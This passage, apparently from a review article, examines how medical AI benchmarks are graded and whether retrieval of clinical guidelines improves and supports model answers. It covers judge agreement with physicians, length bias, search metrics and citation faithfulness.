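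The other scores suggest that this happened often. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which would be odd if the models lacked the rules. OpenEvidence, which is designed to cite sources, scored highest on applying evidence (0.70) but did not lead on matching. It may have cited international sources where the rubric expected Chinese ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit.

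The score for applying evidence is therefore probably a better guide to how often the models used the right rule. It is still low, averaging 0.37.

The recommendation score has a similar weakness. These criteria reward next steps such as repeat tests or a referral, and a model that takes "interpret" literally may explain the results and stop. The omission matters because a doctor would normally want the next steps too, but it may reflect the prompt more than the model's medical knowledge. Rerunning the test with a sentence added to the prompt, asking for the guideline used and the next steps, would show how much of each low score comes from the prompt.

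Zhao and colleagues defend requiring answers to name a source, because clinicians can then check the advice. That is a fair demand of a finished product, but its developer can ask for sources in the product's standing instructions.

### Where physicians and the automatic grader disagree

The grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also the model behind the audit program. It judged each criterion as met or not met. To check its grading, three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics graded one model's answers to 159 laboratory cases, a total of 1,296 judgements. The grader agreed with the majority of the physicians 94.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. When the researchers compared each physician with the other two in a similar way, the average kappa was 0.81.

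Agreement was highest for calculations, where a number is either right or wrong, and lowest for applying evidence, where the grader's kappa was 0.70 and the three physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Doctors can disagree about whether an answer applied a rule properly to the patient, even when a link to the source text makes clear what the rule is.

This check included no standardised cases, which carry nearly half of the benchmark's points. It also used answers from only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it cannot show whether the grader treats different models' styles alike.

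A grader can also be consistently too strict. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 judged that answers met 36.9% of the criteria in a large sample, while two groups of physicians put it at 51.0% and 54.3%. A second, more lenient grader ranked the models similarly, with four of the same top five. As with CPGBench's judge, the ranking seems more dependable than the scores.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied why physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In HealthBench's own check of its grading, usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Some physicians being harsher than others accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case.

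The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous. Real uncertainty in medicine did not change the odds. Benchmark builders could reduce disagreement by supplying missing facts, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

A grader that agrees with physicians is also not necessarily accurate. *Position* illustrates this with 5,105 HealthBench judgements about whether an answer was factually accurate. The grader, GPT-4.1, gave the same verdict as both physicians in 66.2% of them. Even if all those shared verdicts were correct, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on how many of the other judgements it got right. Its position in that range cannot be determined from the physicians' verdicts alone. With a source passage, a reviewer can also check those verdicts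 against the text.

### Longer answers score higher

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the free-text cases. DeepSeek's median answer length grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. On average, the ETS rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters.

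The researchers then adjusted all ten models' scores, taking points from answers longer than the median and adding points to shorter ones. No model changed rank on the laboratory records. On the standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, fell from second to fourth as its score dropped from 0.453 to 0.407. The correction is rough because it applies a slope estimated from two models to all ten.

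Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete, which would not be a flaw in the grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which is not about medicine, supports this explanation. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but two families of writers had almost equal average scores (0.868 and 0.875) even though one wrote more than twice as much as the other. The graders seemed to reward answers for the criteria they covered rather than for their length.

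On one set of clinical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers allowed for which model wrote it. They did not separate the effect of length from that of content either.

Even if longer answers deserve their extra points, rubrics do not usually penalize useless text. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, therefore deducts about 0.03 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system tested on it. This penalty is about half the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured.

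Developers can adapt to such a rule. The MDIA team told its system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. By the formula, that change alone would raise an average answer's score by about 0.05. Doctors may well prefer the shorter answers, but such a gain does not mean the medical advice has improved.

### HealthBench and the missing link to sources

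HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria set by clinicians. OpenAI released it alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians and reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

HealthBench differs from Med Evidence Bench mainly in that its criteria rest on clinicians' judgement, with no formal link to a source. *GAPS* (2025) objects that a reader cannot tell why one point outweighs another or whether a guideline supports a "correct" answer. It instead generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, which makes the sources explicit but leaves more of the interpretation to a model.

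HealthBench Professional may be closer to a guideline test than it appears. *Position* traced the benchmark's criteria about clinical facts and decisions and found that about 86% rested directly on a passage from a guideline or a similar document. In large studies, doctors' adherence to guidelines was only about 55% to 60%. *Position* suggests that clinicians who have to write abstract grading criteria may defer to official documents instead of drawing on their full experience.

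If so, many of the criteria will go out of date when the guidelines change, and someone will have to reread the criteria to find the outdated ones. The records in Med Evidence Bench should make that a simple search, although Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried it on a revised guideline.

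## Whether retrieval finds the right guideline text and improves the answer

A grader can use a rubric with linked sources to see which passage should support an answer. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system has to find that passage among thousands before the model answers. Researchers test the search by itself and also compare a model's answers with and without it. A high search score doesn't guarantee better answers, and some strong models did slightly worse with retrieved passages than without them.

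### How the search works

Retrieval depends first on how developers split the guidelines into chunks. A short chunk can leave out a recommendation's conditions, and a long one may cover several topics and not match any single question well. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites a study of clinical decision support in which accuracy was 87% with chunks adapted to the text and 50% with fixed-size chunks.

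Keyword search ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question. The usual method, BM25, gives rare words more weight:

weight = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Here N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,195 chunks, a word that appears in only five has a weight of 7.5, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. BM25 also gives less credit for each additional repetition of a word and adjusts for the length of the chunk. But it can't match different words for the same thing. For example, a question about "dissolving a clot in the groin" shares almost no words with a recommendation on catheter-directed thrombolysis for iliofemoral DVT.

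Embedding search compares meanings instead. For each chunk, the system multiplies each number in the question's vector by the corresponding number in the chunk's vector, then adds up the products. A higher total means a closer match. The search can link "dissolving a clot" to "thrombolysis", but passages on neighbouring topics, such as thrombolysis for a leg clot and for a lung clot, may get very similar totals.

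Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so a method called reciprocal rank fusion uses only each chunk's position in the two lists. A chunk gets 1/(k + rank) from each search, where k is a constant, often 60, and the system adds the two values. With k = 60, a chunk that comes first in one list and fifth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318. A chunk that comes second in both gets 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323, so it ranks higher.

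A reranker can then reorder the top results. It is a slower model that processes the question and one chunk together and scores how well the chunk answers it. An embedding model processes them separately, so it can miss details that matter only in combination. Reranking every chunk would take too much computation, so developers usually limit it to the top 15 or 20.

### Measuring the search

Recall@k is the share of questions for which the right passage is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank over all Q questions:

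MRR = (1/Q) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

Suppose someone asks three questions, about thrombolysis, compression stockings and cancer tests, and the source passages come up at ranks 1, 2 and 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 1 of 3 questions | 33% |
| Recall@5 | 2 of 3 questions | 67% |
| Recall@10 | 3 of 3 questions | 100% |
| MRR | (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 | 0.53 |

If the system passes ten chunks to the model, the model gets the right text for every question, but with five it has to answer the question about cancer tests without that text. The most useful figure is therefore Recall@k, with k set to the number of chunks the model receives. MRR depends mainly on the top ranks. Moving the third passage from rank 10 to rank 5 would raise MRR only from 0.53 to 0.57, although in a five-chunk system the model would then receive a passage it would otherwise miss.

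Lewis and colleagues tested several search methods on their 10,195 chunks of NICE guidelines. They left out chunks without clinical content, such as lists of committee members, and had GPT-4.1 nano write a question for each remaining chunk. They used 15% of the questions to tune the keyword search and the other 7,901 to test the methods.

| Search | Recall@1 (%) | Recall@5 (%) | Recall@10 (%) | MRR |
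|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2 | 80.6 | 88.7 | 0.625 |
| Embeddings (Voyage-3-Large) | 71.8 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 0.826 |
| Both, merged | 69.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 0.814 |
| Both, merged and reranked | 81.0 | 98.2 | 99.1 | Not calculated |

Embeddings did far better than keywords. Merging the two put the right chunk first slightly less often than embeddings alone, but in the top ten slightly more often. Adding the reranker made the biggest difference to how often the right chunk came first, raising Recall@1 from 69.9% to 81.0%. The paper's abstract gives an MRR of 0.814 next to the 81%, but that MRR is for the search without the reranker. Reranking hardly changed Recall@10, so a system that passes ten chunks to the model gains little from it unless their order affects the answer.

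These scores are probably higher than a hospital would get. GPT-4.1 nano wrote each question from the chunk that answers it, so the question tends to use the chunk's vocabulary and ask about exactly what the chunk contains. Every question can also be answered from a single chunk in the collection, whereas a real patient may need advice from both the blood clot and kidney disease guidelines. Lewis and colleagues found that the search usually failed when the question was too vague. Busy doctors ask vague questions, so a working system has to cope with them. The test is too strict in one respect, because if two chunks contain the same advice, only the one used to write the question counts as right.

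Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, ran a similar test on two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries, using 384 questions that a language model wrote from chunks of the text. Keyword search put the right chunk in the top five for 82.0% of questions and the best embedding model for 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vach and colleagues suspect that embedding models handle specialised medical words badly. The ranking from the NICE study did not hold for these guidelines, so developers would do well to test both methods on their own documents.

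The German team also wrote 85 questions. Four models with retrieval gave 50 wrong answers between them, and one of the researchers traced 40 of these to the search. In some cases, the search mixed up surgery on the artery with stenting. In others, a table had become unreadable when the software extracted it from the PDF, or the answer was spread over several chunks.

### What the faithfulness score leaves out

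Lewis and colleagues then gave several models the top ten chunks and tested them on 70 hand-picked questions. They mainly measured how faithful the answers were to those chunks. o4-mini scored 99.5% with retrieval and 34.8% without it. They present the difference of 64.7 percentage points as a dramatic reduction in hallucination, or invented content.

The comparison isn't fair, because the judge must have checked the claims of models without retrieval against passages they never received. Suppose a closed-book model correctly tells the man with the pelvic clot to take an anticoagulant for at least three months. If the judge checks this against the passage on thrombolysis, the claim counts as unfaithful although it is true. The 34.8% therefore does not mean that two thirds of o4-mini's claims were false. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fast model, scored 55.0% without retrieval, and it probably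 doesn't know that much more medicine than o4-mini. Lewis and colleagues had a reference answer for each of the 70 questions, and grading every version of a model against those would have made a better comparison.

The 99.5% is more informative because it shows that o4-mini kept almost entirely to the text it received. Three answers account for the missing half a percentage point. The lowest-scoring one was marked down because the judge misread the indentation in a list of thyroid tests and took a rule for adults and children to apply only to children.

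Seven clinicians from Britain's National Health Service also rated two models' answers to the same 70 questions, with both models using retrieval. They gave GPT-4.1 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%, and marked no answer as completely wrong. On average, however, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers left out something important, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness score can't detect omissions because it only checks whether the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer, so an answer that recommends thrombolysis without mentioning the bleeding risk would get full marks.

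The clinicians rated only answers produced with retrieval, so their ratings are good evidence that the system worked on these questions but can't show how much retrieval contributed. Lewis and colleagues also conclude that developers should prefer models that don't reason step by step, since GPT-4.1 gave fewer unsafe answers than o4-mini. Two answers out of 70, from one model of each type, is thin evidence for that.

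### When retrieved passages make answers worse

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) reported much less encouraging results in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. The Yale-led team had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 questions from real patients and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages and the answers.

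The researchers had a list of essential facts for each question, 1,924 in total, most of them from expert explanations. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these facts, even partly. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts.

Retrieving these passages did not make the answers more factual. The share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, and the share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The exact size of GPT-4o's six-point drop is uncertain because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual.

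The judgements also suggest how retrieval made answers worse. When the retrieved passages lacked an essential fact, Llama's completeness score was 39.4% with retrieval and 46.7% without it, so the model left out information it would otherwise have included. The models also used irrelevant passages. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

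The team then changed two things. The model now answers the question without documents first, and the system uses the reasoning from that answer as the search query. This helps because a description of symptoms may share few words with a passage on the disease that causes them. A small model, trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance ratings, then discards passages it classes as irrelevant. If no passages are left, the main model answers without them.

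Kim and colleagues tried this on nine models with 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | No retrieval (%) | Ordinary retrieval (%) | Improved retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
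| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The improved retrieval method beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models. Compared with no retrieval, it added 6.6 points for the weakest model and generally less for stronger ones. The two strongest, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, did best without retrieval, although GPT-5.4's one-point loss could be due to chance. On 1,278 difficult published cases from the JAMA medical journals, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the improved method raised it to 84.4%.

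A strong model probably knows most of what these questions test, so the passages add little and can still mislead it. Even with the improved search, experts who checked 27 JAMA cases judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited to be irrelevant. Using the model's own reasoning as the query can also misdirect the search. In one case, the model wrongly suspected a parvovirus infection in a child and searched for evidence on that, so it never received the passages on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease.

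### Why the NICE results look so different

The NICE system searched 300 guidelines, and every question came from one of them. Kim and colleagues searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, textbooks, clinical reference articles and 723,000 guideline passages, which made up little more than 1% of the collection. Their questions came from patients and exam writers who hadn't seen the collection, so it might not contain the answers.

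The two teams also measured different things. Lewis and colleagues counted a search as successful if it returned the chunk the question was based on, and an answer as faithful if it matched the retrieved passages. By that measure, an answer that repeated the passages about Poison Ivy could be perfectly faithful. Kim and colleagues had experts judge whether the passages contained the essential facts and whether the answer was true and complete.

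The search methods also differed, because Kim and colleagues used a single embedding model and no reranker in their ordinary version. This probably matters less, since switching to another embedding model made no consistent difference in their later tests. Dropping Wikipedia and PubMed would not have solved the problem either, because the improved search lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases when they limited it to textbooks, reference articles and guidelines. A small, authoritative collection works well for the questions it covers, but many diagnostic puzzles fall outside it.

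In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding guideline retrieval slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model. Some of the questions were about basic science, such as which cells HIV infects, and the retrieved excerpts didn't contain the answer. After the researchers removed the questions where the models' responses noted this, retrieval raised Llama's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones.

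Retrieval did not help GPT-5.4 on Kim and colleagues' exam questions, but it can help with local guidelines, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training. *An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system for local advice on treating infections. The best version, which used a model run on local computers, gave fully correct answers 84% of the time. Without the guidelines, the same model gave fully correct answers 11% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 46% of the time.

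### The right abstract, a related one or an irrelevant one

Giving a model the text directly shows how it uses the text, independent of search quality. Wang and Chen (2025) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, after testing GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 without documents. Their questions came from 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations, 289 narrative guidelines from US medical societies and insurers, and 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarise the research on a medical question.

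Accuracy was about 90% on the heart recommendations and roughly 60% to 70% on the other two sources. Wang and Chen attribute much of this gap to the clear structure of the heart recommendations, but the tasks were also different. For the heart guidelines, the model judged whether evidence supported a recommendation. Official recommendations nearly always have some support, so a model that always answered yes would probably do well. For the other two sources, the model judged whether a treatment works. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 31.6% of the narrative-guideline questions where the answer was no. For example, it answered that dry needling adds to the benefit of physiotherapy for neck pain, when the guideline reported no added benefit. A tendency to answer yes could explain both the 90% accuracy on the heart recommendations and the 31.6% on these questions.

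Wang and Chen next took 500 Cochrane questions that GPT-5 had got wrong and asked them again with different texts in the prompt.

- With the abstract that the question came from, GPT-5 answered 79% correctly.
- With the three most relevant abstracts from a PubMed search, it answered 23% correctly. The researchers had excluded the source abstract from this search, so the model received only related work.
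- With a random abstract, it answered 10% correctly. Repeating a question can change the answer by chance, so this figure is no sign that random text helps.

The right text therefore made a very large difference and related text a small one. Even with the source abstract, GPT-5 got about a fifth of these questions wrong, but some of those errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4o had written the questions and answers, and in a manual check of 100, only 86 were fully consistent with the abstract. Faulty items are likely to be more common among the questions GPT-5 got wrong.

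The paper also estimates accuracy on all the Cochrane questions. By these estimates, GPT-5 rises from 67.8% to 93.2% with the source abstract and to 75.2% with the PubMed results. The estimates assume that every answer that was right without an abstract would stay right with one. That assumption is unsafe, because Kim and colleagues' results show that extra text can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

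Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, also left out the search and put guideline excerpts straight into the prompt. They used 34 questions on anaesthesia in orthopaedic surgery, and a judge model compared the answers with those of three anaesthetists. The judge chose GPT-4o's answer over the anaesthetist's in 79.4% of comparisons without the excerpts and 91.2% with them. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 95.1% to 97.1%, a difference of two comparisons out of 102.

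GPT-5.2 had almost no room to improve, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with doctors. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and it had access to the guidelines when judging. The anaesthetists had no guidelines, and a limit of two to three sentences may have disadvantaged them more than the models. The judge also tended to choose whichever answer came second, even when both came from the same model.

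### The same model with and without the guideline

Early studies reported large gains from retrieval. Lewis and colleagues cite two from 2024. In one, correct answers on cancer guidelines rose from 57% to 84%, and in the other, accuracy on hepatitis C guidelines rose from 43% to 99%. Older and smaller models still show gains of this size. GPT-4o-mini went from 20.0% to 57.6% correct in Vach and colleagues' study, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 35% to 71% in *RAG-X* (2026).

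A more recent German study, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on 50 questions the researchers wrote about Germany's 156-page guideline for cancer of the mouth. They first compared a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline with other models that mostly lacked it. GPT-5 did best, but it might have beaten the other models without the guideline. So in a second experiment, each of five models answered every question with and without retrieval. The search merged keyword and embedding results, reranked the top 20 and passed five chunks to the model. Claude Sonnet 5 checked each answer against the guideline, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5 and noted whether it contained a hallucination.

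| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Hallucination without (%) | Hallucination with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28 | 4 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by an average of 0.64 points. As in Kim and colleagues' study, weaker models gained the most, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small and could have been due to chance. But no model got worse, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% across all models. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, accuracy rose by an average of 1.11 points, and GPT-5's gain of 0.64 points was too large to attribute to chance.

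The questions suited retrieval. Seventeen of the original 50 asked for details such as the strength of a recommendation or the grade of its evidence, which a model without retrieval can hardly get right unless it has learned this particular guideline. An answer based on sound advice from another country could also lose marks, because the answer key came from the German text. The study therefore shows that retrieval helps a model report what a guideline contains, but it is weaker evidence that a patient would get better treatment.

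Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their human ratings. Three surgeons also scored the answers, and the researchers removed all citations to hide which answers came from a model with the guideline. The surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations may have affected their scores. Their standards also shifted between rounds, since they gave the same system, GPT-5 with the guideline, 3.80 in the first and 4.78 in the second.

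Using Claude as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because its scores agreed closely with the surgeons' and it may have the same bias. Retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, so a preference for long answers is not the explanation. The hallucination figures also depend heavily on who does the marking. In the first round, the surgeons had found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, whereas Claude found them in 36%.

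The researchers rely most on figures that need no judge, especially a Recall@5 of 92%. That is good evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't show that the answers improved. The best evidence of improvement in the study is the fall in hallucination. The fall was large for all five models, and Claude, the judge, compared each answer with a fixed reference, so bias seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, even if the true rates differ from Claude's.

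In a further test, DeepSeek received the correct guideline section directly. Its accuracy score rose to 4.96, with no hallucinations, compared with 4.44 with the search and 4.08 with no guideline. The search therefore produced less than half of this gain, even though the five chunks it retrieved included the right section for 92% of the questions. Some of the shortfall may come from the other chunks, which can distract the model, or from sections that the splitter had divided between chunks.

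A model can also have the right text and misread it. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (Tung, 2025) tested a RAG system on 44 invented cases about PSA, a blood test that can detect prostate cancer early. Over five runs, 95.5% of its recommendations matched a European or American guideline. Five junior doctors scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could look things up. Tung did not test the same model without retrieval, and fixed rules on age and life expectancy settled some cases before the search began, so the study can't show how much retrieval helped.

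The system got two of the 44 cases wrong, both in all five runs. In one, the age rule excluded a 72-year-old with strong risk factors. The other was a 55-year-old man with a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The search found the right European guideline passage, which gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating the test if the level was moderately raised. But the model treated 2.8 as moderately raised and recommended a repeat test the man didn't need.

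## Whether the answer rests on the text it cites

Many retrieval systems attach citations to their answers. A citation helps a doctor only if the source exists, supports the particular claim and applies to the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that an ordinary list of sources often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes not even that. To learn whether a source supports a claim, someone has to compare the two.

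### How support is tested

Researchers first split the answer into claims, because an answer with nine sound statements and one invented dose is only partly supported. Some treat each sentence as a claim, while others, including Ji, Kwak and colleagues in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), break sentences into single facts. The choice affects the score. If a sentence gives a drug, a dose and a duration, and the source lacks only the duration, the sentence fails as a single claim but scores two out of three when split into facts.

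The next step is to find the text to check each claim against. Depending on the study, this may be only the words the model quoted, every passage it received, or the abstract of an article it cited. A claim is more likely to pass if the judge has more text to search.

A person or a program then decides how well the text supports the claim. Liu and colleagues tell their judge model to assess "evidential support, not topical overlap", so a passage on the right disease isn't enough if it lacks the specific figure in the claim. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) instead uses a natural language inference model, a smaller program trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

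Suppose a model quotes NICE's recommendation on thrombolysis as far as the 14-day limit, but stops before the bleeding risk. The quote would support these four claims to very different degrees:

| Claim in the answer | Does the quote establish it? |
|---|---|
| Doctors can consider thrombolysis for some people with symptoms of less than 14 days | Fully |
| Doctors can consider it for some people with symptoms of less than 14 days and a low risk of bleeding | Partly, because the quote leaves out bleeding |
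| It halves the risk of long-term swelling | Not at all |
| The limit is 21 days | No, the quote contradicts it |

The claim about bleeding is true, and the evidence missing from the quote appears a few words later in the same recommendation. A judge will pass the claim only if it receives the whole recommendation, not just the quote.

An answer may repeat facts about the patient from the question, such as that his symptoms began five days ago. A checker that sees only the guideline would mark these facts as unsupported, so most careful designs also give it the question.

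### Exact quotes that cover only part of a claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can supply everything a doctor needs to check an answer on the spot. They used three American Heart Association guidelines (on preventing heart disease, on high blood pressure and on cholesterol) and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of these documents. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

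Fourteen models answered from the same retrieved sections, so differences in the search could not affect the comparison. The search found the section the question was based on about 92% of the time. Each model was prompted to write two or three short sentences and to follow every claim with a short quote, copied word for word from one of the sections.

The researchers then put every sentence that made a clinical claim through three checks:

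1. Does the claim have a citation? A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
2. Do the quoted words appear in the cited section? A program checks this, and allows for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
3. Do the quotes establish the whole claim? DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge, received only the question, the claim and its quotes.

Finally, when a claim went beyond its quote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections the answering model had received for text that supported the rest of the claim. The table shows the results of each step for two models' claims.

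| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 536 |
| With at least one exact quote | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) |
| Fully supported by their quotes | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) |
| Fully supported after the search for better quotes | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) |

Both models copied text almost perfectly. Claude Opus 5 lost most of its claims at the support check, nearly all of them because the quoted text supported them only in part. Only two of its 645 quoted claims had no support, and none of its quotes contradicted a claim.

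In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant woman about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote gave the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A doctor would have to open the guideline to confirm it, and the quotes are meant to make that unnecessary.

Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more evidence, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Among claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, about 45% of its quoted claims would have been fully supported instead of 38%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

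The prompt had a larger effect. The researchers first asked for a short quote, and Claude Opus 5 may have followed that more literally than GPT-5.4 did. When they instead asked for a quote that supports every point in the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Results with the original prompt also varied somewhat between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored about 43% in two repeats, so 37.1% was the lowest of its three results.

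The judge seems to have been slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed with it closely (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). Both accepted all 30 claims the judge called fully supported. But of the 30 it called partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its 37.1% would become roughly 46%. Two other judge models also put Claude Opus 5 well below GPT-5.4.

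### Poor quoting and invention

When a quote doesn't fully support a claim, the model may have made up the unsupported part, or it may have had the evidence and quoted too little of it. The search for better quotes suggests that quoting too little was much more common. It found the missing evidence for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims from Claude Opus 5 that added something not in the quote.

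That left 98 of its 658 claims:

- 13 had no exact quote, so the researchers did not assess their support.
- 31 contained something for which there was no better quote. These are the likeliest inventions.
- 54 distorted the guideline, by the judge's reckoning. In 40 of them, the model had made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. The others applied advice to too many people or turned an association into a cause.

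The distortions may be the most important errors, although they are few. Turning "consider" into "should" changes the advice, and quoting a longer passage would not fix that. The count is uncertain, because a second judge, GPT-5-mini, found 22 cases of inflated strength where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had found 40.

The 85.1% is probably a little too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both searched for the evidence and decided whether it was sufficient. A program confirmed that each new quote appeared in the guideline, but no person or second model checked that the quote established the missing part of the claim.

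The other models show the same pattern. Eleven of the fourteen attached exact quotes to at least 90% of their claims. Among those eleven, the share of fully supported claims ranged from 33.1% for Kimi K3 to 78.3% for GPT-5-mini, a gap of 45 percentage points. After the search for better quotes, the share ranged from 81.6% to 92.8%, a gap of 11 points. The larger models therefore differed much more in how well they quoted than in how closely they kept to the text.

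The three remaining models, all small, had trouble with the quotes themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the wording so often that 31% of its quotes failed the check. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. When a looser rule let each citation cover up to five claims, the share of its claims with a citation rose from 50% to 86%. A reader could probably match those citations to the claims, but would have to do so without help.

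The faithfulness score of 99.5% for o4-mini on NICE guidelines came from a judge that compared each claim with all ten retrieved passages. That score is therefore most comparable to the 85.1% or 92.7% here after the search, not the 37.1% or 75.6% before it. A system can be highly faithful to the passages it received and still give the reader quotes that prove only part of the answer.

### What RAG-X calls a lucky guess

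Even when the retrieved text supports a claim, the model might have made the same claim without it, having learned the fact in training. *RAG-X* tries to separate answers that use the retrieved evidence from answers that only appear to. One of its tests, GuidelineQA, has 59 expert-written questions about 11 documents from the US Preventive Services Task Force.

The best system combined Llama-3.1-8B with a search that passed it three chunks of text. It answered about 42 of the 59 questions accurately (71%), but the search found the answer for only 34 of the 59 (57.6%). If the check on the search was reliable, at least eight accurate answers came without the right passage.

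*RAG-X* sorts the answers by whether the search found the reference answer and by how closely the answer follows the retrieved text. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rates the second as an adherence score.

| | Adherence of 0.7 or more | Adherence below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the answer | 29 (49.2%): effective use | 5 (8.5%): evidence ignored |
| Search missed the answer | 20 (33.9%): "lucky guess" | 5 (8.5%): "correct rejection" |

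*RAG-X* describes a "lucky guess" as a right answer without evidence, but neither of the two measures it uses to sort answers records whether the answer was right. Based on the totals, anywhere from three to all 20 of the lucky guesses could have been accurate. The lower figure assumes that all 39 answers in the other three categories were accurate.

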